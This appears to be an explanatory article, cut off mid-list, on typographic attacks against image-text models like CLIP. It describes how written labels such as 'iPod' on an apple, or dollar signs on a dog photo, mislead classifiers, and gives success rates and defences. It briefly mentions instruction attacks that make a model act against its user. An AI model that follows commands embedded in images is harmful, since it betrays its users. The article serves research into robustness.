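# Shared image and text concepts in vision-language models, and typographic attacks that exploit them

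## How image-text models work and what a typographic attack is

Some AI models will classify a photograph of an apple as an iPod if the apple has a paper label reading "iPod." OpenAI's image-text model CLIP made this mistake in a 2021 experiment, and OpenAI named the trick a typographic attack. The term now covers any readable text, placed in an image or on an object, that makes a model answer wrongly or act against its user's wishes.

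Models that handle images and text together sort photographs, answer questions about documents and guide some robots. Much of this work requires reading words inside the picture, such as those on a road sign or a chart. Typographic attacks, which use text in an image to mislead a model, exploit this ability that users want. A common explanation for why they work is that the models represent a thing and its written name in the same way. To judge that explanation, readers need to know how the models turn pictures and words into numbers, and where written text can change the result.

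### CLIP's two encoders

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both networks from scratch on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each encoder ends in a projection into a shared vector space, called the joint embedding space, where CLIP can compare any picture with any phrase. It does this using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

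Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs, with *N* set to 32,768. For each batch the system computes the similarity of every image with every caption. That makes *N*² values, of which only *N* belong to true pairs. Let $u_i$ be the vector of image *i* and $v_j$ the vector of caption *j*, both scaled to length 1, and let $s_{ij} = \alpha\,(u_i \cdot v_j)$ be their cosine similarity times a scaling factor $\alpha$. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then

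$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image *i* out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption *i*. Training raises both by pulling matching pairs together and pushing mismatched pairs apart. The factor $\alpha$ is learned, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

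The loss rewards a correct match between image and caption, regardless of which visual cues produce it. If a photograph of a shop has a caption containing the shop's name, and the name also appears on the sign, the letter shapes help identify the right caption. Captions that repeat text visible in the image are *parrot captions*, and *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) attributes much of CLIP's sensitivity to writing to them. Words in a picture reach the model as pixels and never pass through the text encoder, so the image encoder has to learn on its own how letter shapes relate to captions. It evidently does, since Radford and colleagues list text recognition among the tasks CLIP learned during training.

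### Classification without training examples

To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes the candidate labels, typically in a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each one into a vector, and CLIP picks the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled example images. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

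CLIP converts the similarities to probabilities by multiplying them by the learned factor and passing them through a softmax, a function that turns a set of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The following invented figures, which assume two candidate labels and a factor of 100, show how CLIP can label the apple an iPod.

| Photograph | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | Probability of "apple" | Probability of "iPod" |
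|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.27 | 0.21 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Apple with "iPod" label | 0.25 | 0.28 | 4.7% | 95.3% |

For the clean photograph, the scores are 27 for "apple" and 21 for "iPod", so the probability of "apple" is $e^{27}/(e^{27}+e^{21})$, or about 0.998. With the label in view, the scores become 25 and 28, and the probability of "iPod" is $e^{28}/(e^{25}+e^{28})$, or about 0.953.

In this example, the label lowers the photograph's similarity to "apple" by only 0.02, but it also adds a slightly stronger match to "iPod". Multiplying the similarities by 100 makes the percentages lopsided (without it, the labelled photograph would score 50.7% to 49.3%) but does not change which candidate ranks first. The list of candidates matters more, because CLIP could not have answered "iPod" if the user had not included it, although the label might still have pushed the model toward a related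 wrong answer.

### From patches to a single vector

Three of the eight image encoders that Radford and colleagues trained were vision transformers, a design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds information about the patch's position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 14 pixels wide gives a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. The model then adds one more vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. The model uses the class token's final value as its summary of the whole image.

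The 257 vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a small network that processes every position separately, and a set of attention heads that move information between positions. For a given position *i*, a head assigns a weight $A_{ij}$ to every position *j*, with the weights summing to 1, and then computes

$$o_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a vector that the head extracts from position *j*. The "Large" version of the design has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in total.

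A layer adds its output to the vector already at that position and does not overwrite it. The running total is known as the residual stream. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, write the attention step for the class token as

$$h^{\ell+1}_{\text{cls}} = z^{\ell}_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{i=1}^{H} \mathcal{H}_{i,\ell,\text{cls}}$$

Here $z^{\ell}_{\text{cls}}$ is the class token's current value in layer $\ell$, and each term in the sum is the contribution of one of the *H* heads. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can set one head's term to zero and measure what changes.

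When CLIP uses a vision transformer, it compares only the class token's final value with the candidate texts. The word "iPod" on the labelled apple can therefore affect the answer only if attention heads carry information from the patches that show letters into the class token, either directly or through other patches. The other five CLIP encoders were ResNets, an older convolutional design with no class token. OpenAI found its multimodal neurons in one of these, so the attack evidently does not require a class token.

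### Adding a language model

Unlike CLIP, which can only rank texts it is given, a generative vision-language model writes its own answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such models into three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, an early open model in which this mechanism is just a learned matrix. Multiplying the patch vectors $Z_v$ from a CLIP encoder by this matrix, $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, gives them the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. Liu, Li and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. They kept the CLIP encoder frozen throughout,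 so whatever it had learned about written words carried over to LLaVA unchanged.

Later models vary this design. Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring patch vectors to leave 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its encoder is a SigLIP model, which is closely related to CLIP but uses a different loss. The developers of Qwen 2.5 VL trained its encoder first with a CLIP-style objective, then together with the language model. The patch vectors then enter the language model's context like the vectors of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

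*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model of this kind receives many patch vectors and often no class token. The apple and its label can therefore reach the language model separately, without first having to share one summary vector. But the words in the image also sit in the same sequence as the user's typed question, and nothing in this arrangement by itself marks them as less trustworthy.

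Some current models don't use a CLIP-style encoder. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that most still use a pretrained encoder, but that Kimi K3's encoder is trained from scratch together with the language model, and that some models have no encoder and take in pixel patches directly. Google's Gemma-4 12B has no encoder, but Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that its early layers behave much like one. They gave the model the same image with no caption, with a matching caption and with mismatched captions, and compared the internal image vectors. The vectors stayed nearly identical up to layer 12 of 48 and then diverged, so the captions had little effect on how the early layers represented the image.

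### Three meanings of "shared representation"

People discussing typographic attacks often say that a model "shares" a representation between images and text. The phrase has at least three meanings, and it is confusing partly because "text" can mean either typed words or a picture of letters.

In the first sense, a single neuron responds to several forms of one concept. OpenAI described a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP that responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book character. All three inputs are images because this kind of multimodal neuron sits inside the image encoder. It connects pictures of objects with pictures of words and does not process typed text.

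The joint embedding space is shared in a different way, by letting CLIP compare the image encoder's outputs with the text encoder's. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two completely separate regions of this space. This modality gap exists even in models with random weights, and contrastive training preserves it. A photograph of an iPod and the typed word "iPod" therefore have different vectors. Training only ensures that the photograph's vector is closer to that of "iPod" than to those of other phrases, which is all that zero-shot classification requires.

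It is unclear whether the gap is harmful. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), most attempts to remove it from trained models made them worse at matching images and texts. But *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes a change to training that narrowed the gap and improved zero-shot classification. The gap offers no obvious protection against a paper label, because it separates pictures from typed text, and a photograph of the letters "iPod" is a picture.

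The third meaning concerns features inside a language model. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations that stands for a concept, and it may be spread over many neurons. For example, OpenAI found no "San Francisco" neuron in CLIP, although the model could often recognise photographs of the city. OpenAI suspected that a direction or some more complex structure carried the information. In a generative vision-language model, one feature might be active both for the typed word "apple" and for the visual tokens of an apple. Harwath and colleagues cite earlier work that gives some reason to expect this, because it found that visual tokens became more closely aligned with language deeper in the model.

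Evidence for one of these kinds of sharing is not evidence for the others. Finding a shared neuron or feature also does not show that it causes the wrong answer. To establish that, researchers have to change the neuron or feature and see whether the answer changes.

### Four possible causes

It is unclear whether shared representations themselves make these models easier to hijack or whether other factors explain more. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, states that typographic attacks "exploit CLIP's joint embedding space". Every CLIP-like model has such a space, so if two of them differ greatly in how often a label fools them, the space alone cannot explain the difference. There are four possible causes to choose between, and each leads to a prediction that researchers can test.

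If shared concepts cause the vulnerability, separating written words from depicted objects inside a model should weaken the attack, and should be hard to do without harming recognition. If training data is the main cause, vulnerability should vary among models with the same architecture according to how many of their training captions repeat words in the picture. If architecture is a cause, vulnerability should differ between models trained on the same data but with different encoder types, patch sizes or language model sizes.

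The fourth candidate is how the model handles untrusted text. A model might represent the apple and the label separately and correctly, and still answer "iPod" because nothing in its training or instructions establishes which one the user is asking about. Then a clearer question or a rule about whose text counts should help, even if the internal representations stay the same.

These causes can operate together, and comparing published models will rarely separate them. Brown and colleagues, writing about vision encoders in general, note that released models differ in data, architecture and computing budget at once. For this reason, they trained every model in their study from scratch on the same data. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SCAM*, a benchmark of photographed attacks, that training data and architecture both influence susceptibility.

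### Label attacks and instruction attacks

Typographic attacks come in two kinds. A label attack names a wrong object, such as "iPod" on the apple or "taxi" next to a clock in the SCAM photographs. An instruction attack contains a command, such as one to abandon the user's task and do something else. A label can make CLIP misclassify an image, but CLIP alone cannot carry out a command because it only produces similarity scores. Instruction attacks require a model that generates text or controls some action. They seem more likely to succeed because of how the model handles untrusted text than because it confuses objects with their names.

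Label attacks depend far more on what the text means than on how it looks. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) altered only the inserted text in 600 attacked images, then asked two generative models questions about the images. Average accuracy was 88.9% on the clean images and 57.1% under attack. Changing the text's appearance, such as by blurring it, rotating it or using another font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing or replacing its meaning, such as by swapping "pen" for "object", substituting nonsense characters or deleting the text, raised it to 86.6%. The comparison is not quite even because the second group includes deletion, but the result fits the view that these attacks work because the models read the text, not because the text disrupts the image visually.

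### Measuring the damage

The most common measure of a typographic attack's effect is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on attacked ones, in percentage points. It is most informative when the two sets of images differ only in the attack text. Westerhoff and colleagues photographed objects beside handwritten sticky notes and made the clean versions by covering the writing with the note's own colour, so the object, the lighting and the note stayed the same.

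The text confusion rate counts only the cases in which the model gives the written word as its answer. A drop in accuracy also includes other errors, such as classifying an apple as a pear when its label says something else. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) calls the same quantity the targeted attack success rate, and computes it only on images that the model classified correctly before the attack (30,940 out of 50,000), so that existing errors do not inflate the result. Liu, Ye and colleagues define the vulnerability itself as a case where the written word is a much more probable answer than the true object.

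The format of the test affects both numbers. In SCAM, CLIP-like models choose between two labels, the object and the attack word, and generative models answer a question with the same two options. Every error therefore means the model chose the attack word, and random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy well below 50% means the model systematically favors the writing over the object. With a thousand candidate labels, the same model could also choose many wrong labels other than the attack word.

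Evaluating a defence also requires measuring the loss on clean images, which is how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Hufe and colleagues limit this loss to one percentage point on a 100-category version of ImageNet. Lu and colleagues also report a harm rate, the share of correct answers on attacked images that their defence turns into wrong ones. A defence that left a model unable to read would lower accuracy only a little on clean photographs of animals but a great deal on street signs, so Lu and colleagues include questions that a model can answer only by reading text in the picture.

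## Multimodal neurons in CLIP and the apple labelled "iPod"

The photograph of the labelled apple comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a study of individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder published two months after OpenAI announced CLIP. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. He suggested the attack once the team saw that the model used written words to classify images.

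The study gives strong evidence that CLIP has neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. It gives weaker evidence for its claim that these neurons are the reason a paper label can change CLIP's answer.

### Human neurons that respond to a face and a name

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's neurons with some that neuroscientists found in the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a neuron fire, and later showed the patient three to eight different views of what those pictures showed.

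One neuron in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters "Halle Berry". It did not fire for other images of Catwoman. An electrode in another patient recorded responses to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera", and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

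Responses like these were rare. The electrodes recorded 993 units (single neurons, or small groups that the researchers could not separate). Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 responded consistently to different views of the same subject, and only eight responded selectively to an individual and to the matching name. Some units responded to two different people, and a half-hour session can test only a tiny part of what a neuron might respond to, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each neuron stands for exactly one thing.

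Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of them (27%) also responded to the written name. The comparable figure from 2005 is 6%, but the two teams selected their units differently, so the numbers do not show a trend.

The comparison with the brain is suggestive but does little to explain CLIP's mistakes. People also have neurons that respond to both a thing and its name, yet they do not mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that patients who have lost parts of this brain region on both sides can generally still perceive images normally, which suggests that the human neurons matter more for memory than for recognition. CLIP's multimodal neurons, by contrast, are in the last layers of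 the image encoder and feed directly into its answer.

### How Goh and colleagues examined CLIP's neurons

A neuron in an artificial network computes a number, called its activation, from the input. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but focused on RN50x4, whose image encoder is a ResNet-50 scaled up about four times. They combined several methods because each can mislead on its own.

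Feature visualisation produces an artificial image that makes a chosen neuron fire strongly. A program adjusts the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the activation. This works poorly for a neuron that responds to faces, logos and words alike, because the resulting image tends to be a jumble or to show only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the process toward one type of image at a time by maximising

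$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\left(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\right)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the activity that image $x$ causes in an earlier layer, and $f$ is the rest of the computation leading to the neuron. The weights $w$ come from a simple classifier trained to tell one type of image, such as pictures of text, from ordinary photographs. The first term is higher for images that activate the neuron, and the second is higher for images of the chosen type. Multiplying by the gradient $\nabla f$ filters out activity in the earlier layer that has no effect on the neuron. When the chosen type was text, this procedure produced words expressing shock for a neuron that responds to surprise.

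Because these images are synthetic, the researchers also looked at the real images that activated each neuron most. To test whether neurons respond to written words, they rendered English words as images and recorded which words produced the strongest response. This test is the most relevant to typographic attacks, because an image containing only a word has no object for the neuron to respond to.

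The images that activate a neuron most strongly can still give a false impression of what it usually responds to. For a few neurons, the researchers therefore divided the range of activations into equal steps, sampled the same number of images from each step, and had a person sort the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The results show what an image is likely to contain when the neuron fires at a given strength, but not how many relevant images fail to activate it.

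### What the neurons respond to

The "Spider-Man" neuron is number 244 in the layer that Goh and colleagues studied. Besides spiders and the costumed hero, it responds to drawings of other characters from the films and comics and to text about them. They compared it with a neuron that detects people in Inception v1, an older network trained only to classify images. That neuron responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

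Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a dedicated neuron in every CLIP model. They hand-labelled about 650 images for this neuron in RN50x4. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence, and its activation was negative for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. The researchers compare such neurons to topics, with the person as the strongest trigger and a range of weaker associations.

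The researchers classified a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer to estimate how common understandable neurons are. They judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things that each made sense separately. The researchers could not explain the remaining 6%, or three neurons. The 76% includes every neuron that a person could describe, not only those that link objects with their names. Some of these neurons respond mainly to spelling, such as one for words ending in "-ing".

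CLIP can also recognise many things that have no dedicated neuron. It represents most of the people it can identify with combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for instance, helps represent Pence. OpenAI found no "San Francisco" neuron and could not break the concept down into simpler units such as "California" and "city".

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2025) traced how each neuron affects CLIP's output through the later attention heads, and found that each one corresponds to multiple, often unrelated, concepts, such as ships and cars. The researchers then fooled CLIP with generated images containing things that shared neurons with a wrong class. So neurons shared between two kinds of object can also cause errors.

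Some neurons in RN50x4 seem to combine concepts because their names are spelled alike. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues suspected this explanation but could not rule out coincidence.

CLIP's image encoder also links pictures of single words by both spelling and meaning. The researchers recorded the activations for an image of a word and subtracted the average for 10,000 English words, to remove what all black text on a white background has in common. After this, the words closest to "Xbox" included "Nintendo", "PlayStation" and "console", but also "box" and "lightbox". Those closest to "France" included "Paris" and "French", but also "Francis". The model's ability to link words by meaning was mostly limited to the Latin alphabet. The researchers found no word in another script that the model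 could connect to its meaning, although Chinese or Arabic writing did activate the neurons for the corresponding regions.

### From dollar signs to a piggy bank

OpenAI's clearest example of an attack uses the "finance" neuron, number 1330, which responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to a row of three dollar signs. The effect is easiest to follow in a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished network. Leaving out constants, its score for class *c* is

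$$s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of neuron *k* and $w_{c,k}$ is how much that neuron counts toward the class. Training sets these weights using labelled photographs. Zero-shot classification works in roughly the same way, except that the text encoder's vector for each label determines the weights.

1. Photographs of piggy banks activate the finance neuron, so training gives that neuron a positive weight for the class "piggy bank".
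2. Someone adds dollar signs to a photograph of a dog, and the finance neuron fires.
3. The score for "piggy bank" rises by the neuron's weight times the increase in its activation.
4. If the rise is large enough, "piggy bank" overtakes every breed of dog, even if the neurons that respond to dogs are still active.

The score for "piggy bank" is a sum that includes the neuron's activation, so a dollar sign that activates the neuron as strongly as a china pig does adds just as much to the score. A few neurons can decide the outcome. When Goh and colleagues limited a probe to an average of three neurons per class, its top five guesses included the correct answer for 56.4% of ImageNet images. That is poor for a modern classifier but impressive for one that uses so few neurons.

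The researchers measured how often such attacks succeed by adding text at the same eight positions in 1,000 ImageNet images. An attack counted as a success if the target class ranked first with the text but not without it. In one example, the model gave "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5% for a photograph of a chihuahua, but gave "pizza" 83.7% when the word "pizza" was added. It classified a meerkat covered with the word "iPod" as an iPod with a probability of 95.5% and as a meerkat with a probability of 0.2%. The following results are for linear probes.

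| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most effective attacks had a success rate of 97% while changing about 7% of the pixels. These rates are a poor guide to how well an average word would work, because the researchers selected texts that seemed promising. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text. They found others, including "shark", "pizza" and "iPod", by searching ImageNet class names for short ones that made effective attacks. Even without added text, the classifier labelled only 74.2% of the images correctly.

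Chelsea Voss, who ran these experiments, confirmed that the attack also worked on zero-shot classification, where she found examples using real objects. The team photographed common items with handwritten labels on them, and CLIP classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod with near certainty. Goh and colleagues compare this to the adversarial patch, a printed sticker that can make a network classify almost anything as a toaster, for example. An attacker needs a computer to design such a patch but can make a paper label with only a pen and a rough idea of how the model behaves.

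### Reading or sharing?

Goh and colleagues write that typographic attacks "only work for models with multimodal neurons". Their experiments do not establish this, because a model without multimodal neurons could also be fooled if it reads text well. Suppose an image encoder had one set of neurons for pictures of iPods and a separate set for the written word "iPod". Contrastive training could still connect both sets to captions that mention iPods. In zero-shot classification, the paper label on the apple would then match the candidate "iPod" without activating the neurons for pictures of iPods.

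CLIP can read words in images. Fort, in *Pixels still beat text* (2021), pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 images, which are small and fall into ten categories. Adding the correct name raised CLIP's accuracy on 10,000 images from 87.37% to 100%. But a system that could read the ten names and recognise no objects would also have scored 100%. The result shows how much text influences CLIP's answers, but not whether the same neurons respond to words and objects.

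The linear probes provide better evidence of sharing, because they don't use the text encoder. The probe learned the class "waste container" from photographs of waste containers, but the word "trash" triggered that class in 95.4% of the test images. The simplest explanation is that the word and the object activate some of the same neurons. When Goh and colleagues looked inside the model, they found a neuron that responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", as well as to necklaces.

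This explanation has a weakness, since real bins often have writing on them. If enough of the training photographs showed the word "trash", the probe could have learned to rely on a neuron that responds only to text. That seems less likely for "meow", which rarely appears in photographs of Siamese cats, but the "meow" attack succeeded less than half as often as the "trash" attack.

A direct test would suppress the finance neuron while the dollar signs are in the image and check whether CLIP recognizes the dog again. For emotions, the team instead raised the activation of single neurons on a blank image and confirmed that CLIP's score for the corresponding emotion word went up. This shows that the neurons can influence the answer, but not that a typographic attack depends on them. Other researchers have since tested the sharing of image and text concepts more directly, and some have switched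 off the attention heads that carry text.

Comparing CLIP with older classifiers does not settle the matter either. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) tested CLIP and ResNeXt, a network trained only on images, on pictures with conflicting text and concluded that CLIP tends to "read first, look later". But ResNeXt can't read and also has no neurons that link words to objects, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the result. The text also did not always change CLIP's answer. The word "bike" in small letters on a picture of a Model T Ford only lowered its confidence, while "oxcart" in larger letters changed the answer. CLIP classified an apple labelled "beetle" as a "bee", which could reflect a connection between the two insects or merely the words' shared first three letters.

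It is also debatable whether "iPod" is a mistake. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and someone who photographs an apple with a large "iPod" label on it would probably mention the label. If the only candidate captions are the names of objects, none describes a labelled apple, and "iPod" may be the best available. Within days of the study's publication, users reported that more explicit candidate captions corrected some but not all of OpenAI's examples. Where this worked, the image vector must still have contained information about the apple.

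However, a clearer question did not help CLIP in another of the team's experiments. In the Stroop effect, people are slower and make more errors when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. Goh and colleagues showed CLIP pictures of such words and had it complete the phrase "my favorite word, written in the color" by choosing a colour name. This wording refers to the ink colour, but CLIP had a very high error rate. The researchers note that CLIP, unlike people, cannot take more time over a difficult case. The experiment makes it harder to blame the errors entirely on ambiguous labels, unless the words around the colour name have little effect on the output of CLIP's text encoder.

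Goh and colleagues also examined an earlier version of the model that had learned to predict text, as a language model does, without the contrastive loss. Its features looked "pretty similar" to those of the contrastive model. Multimodal neurons therefore probably don't require contrastive training, and learning from images paired with text may be enough. The team did not report whether a paper label also fooled the earlier version.

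## Tests of whether CLIP treats a word and its object as one concept

Two studies tested whether CLIP's image encoder represents a written word in the same way as the thing it names, and their results appear to conflict. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) found that the encoder can match a picture of the word "playground" with a photograph of a playground. *Language-biased image classification* (Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, 2022) concluded that written words and pictured objects do not share a representation of meaning in the encoder. If Lemesle and colleagues are right, multimodal neurons are probably not the main reason a paper label fools CLIP.

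### How written words interfere with people

Lemesle and colleagues borrowed their test from psychology. In a picture-word interference experiment, people name a picture while trying to ignore a word printed across it. They take longer to say "bear" when the word is "whale" than when it is "house", an example from Hutson and Damian's *Semantic gradients in picture-word interference tasks* (2014). Bürki, Elbuy and colleagues estimated the extra delay from a related word at about 21 milliseconds, using up to 105 experiments, in *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference?* (2020). The delay is longer when people are slow to answer. Fuhrmeister and Bürki estimated it at 6 milliseconds for the fastest fifth of responses and 48 for the slowest fifth in *Distributional properties of semantic interference in picture naming* (2021).

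The Stroop effect is a similar interference between a colour word and the colour of its ink. Psychologists disagree about what causes picture-word interference. Some think that "bear" and "whale" compete while the speaker is choosing a word. Others think the speaker has already prepared to say "whale" and takes longer to discard it because a whale is an animal, and so a plausible answer. According to Lemesle and colleagues, most theories still assume that a written word and a picture activate a shared representation of meaning, which would explain why related words interfere more.

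### Words pasted over 274 pictures

Lemesle and colleagues ran a version of this test on CLIP by pasting each of 150 words onto each of 274 pictures, making 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". CLIP then classified each image using either the broad words or the specific words as labels. The table shows how often the pasted word changed CLIP's answer from the one it gave for the clean picture.

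| Word in the picture | Answer changed, 12 broad labels | Answer changed, 138 specific labels |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, such as "animal" | 92.8% | 41.2% |
| Specific, such as "dog" | 28.3% | 74.0% |

When the pasted word was one of the candidates, over 93% of the changed answers were that word. Otherwise, CLIP often chose something related. For specific words, 36% of the changed answers were the pasted word's broad category, such as "animal" for "dog", compared with less than 10% expected from random choices. CLIP therefore responded to what the words meant as well as how they were spelled. Nonsense had less effect. In a separate experiment, "animal" changed 57.7% of answers, while the invented word "atipol" changed 26.6% and "mzwxnmsczp" changed 18.3%.

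The researchers then checked whether a word was more likely to change CLIP's answer when it was close in meaning to the original answer. They measured closeness with Word2Vec, a model that represents words as vectors based on how people use them in text. Closeness in meaning made no apparent difference, since the similarities had much the same distribution whether or not the answer changed. Similar spelling did not matter either. The results were the same for six versions of CLIP, including the RN50x4 model in which Goh and colleagues studied multimodal neurons.

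Lemesle and colleagues found that the written word "dog" had about the same influence whether the picture underneath showed a wolf or a car. If the word activated the same representation as a photograph of a dog, it should also partly activate the representations of similar animals, as the photograph would, and its effect should depend on the picture. The finding suggests that the image encoder represents the word separately from the objects, which counts against a shared concept as the cause of typographic attacks.

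There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. Hutson and Damian found that people's interference also hardly depends on how closely a related word and picture are connected, so the absence of a gradual effect does not clearly differ from human behaviour. Lemesle and colleagues paired every word with every picture, so most pairs were unrelated, and an effect limited to the few related pairs could have been hard to see. Finally, even a model with completely separate representations should be easier to push from "wolf" to "dog" than from "car" to "dog", since a wolf already looks like a dog. The lack of even this effect suggests that the pasted words were often strong enough to determine the model's answer regardless of the picture.

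A second analysis avoids these problems. The researchers compared the image encoder's vectors for 156 pictures and found that pictures from the same broad category clustered together. Pasting the word "animal" on all the pictures made their vectors more alike but left the clusters in place, and pasting "person" had almost the same effect. The pictures with "animal" on them did not move toward clean pictures of animals in particular, as they should have if CLIP had a shared concept of animals. This is better evidence against sharing, although a comparison of whole vectors could miss a small number of shared neurons.

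Lemesle and colleagues also tested whether the task was ambiguous. With specific words and labels, the rate of changed answers was 74%. It fell only to between 63% and 70% when the candidate captions mentioned a red word over a picture of the object, and to 35% when they also stated which word it was. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the effect but not all of it, and a user would have to know the attack word to write the captions that helped most.

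### Colour words and "zarp"

CLIP differs from people more clearly on the Stroop test. People mostly slow down, whereas CLIP makes many errors, as Goh and colleagues had found. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) showed CLIP colour words in mismatched ink on a white background. CLIP chose the colour the word named for 81.1% of the images and the ink colour for 16.7%.

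In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with nonsense words. With scrambled colour words such as "GRIV", CLIP named the ink correctly about 78% of the time. When the researchers printed the made-up word "zarp" in ten colours and added it to the candidate colours, CLIP chose "zarp" every time.

There is no object or colour called "zarp", so CLIP must have matched the letters in the image with the typed letters in the candidate label. Writing can therefore override what a picture shows even when CLIP has no concept shared between the word and an object or colour. For real words, a shared concept might still make the attack stronger.

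### Matching photographs with pictures of words

Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether CLIP's image encoder links words to objects without the text encoder. They replaced each typed label with a picture of the word and used the image encoder to match photographs to these pictures. The encoder matched the right word to 15.6% of photographs in Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene, and to 10.6% in ImageNet. Random guessing would score about 0.3% and 0.1%. With typed labels and the text encoder, the same model scored 37.3% and 56.7%.

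The image encoder therefore links words with the things they name, but much more weakly than CLIP links typed labels with photographs. These scores may overstate the link, because some photographs contain writing. For example, a picture of the word "bakery" could match a photograph of a bakery because of the sign above the door.

CLIP can also read strings that have no meaning. Given a picture of random letters, it picked the matching typed string out of 20,000 in 61.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for real words. Materzyńska and colleagues took this as a sign that CLIP processes letters separately from what they mean.

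In *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, Vennam, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using only CLIP's vectors for pictures of the text. Classifiers trained on one font generally worked on others. When the researchers scrambled the letters or replaced them using a cipher, performance was poor on the same font and close to chance on others. CLIP's image encoder must therefore represent some of the text's meaning as well as its spelling, even for qualities such as sentiment that have no obvious visual form.

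### A projection that removes spelling

To find out whether reading and object recognition are separable, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix $W$ that maps CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors to fewer dimensions. They left CLIP itself unchanged. Each training example had five parts:

- $p$, a photograph from ImageNet
- $n$, the typed name of its object
- $w$, a picture of a random word or nonsense string
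- $t$, the same string as typed text
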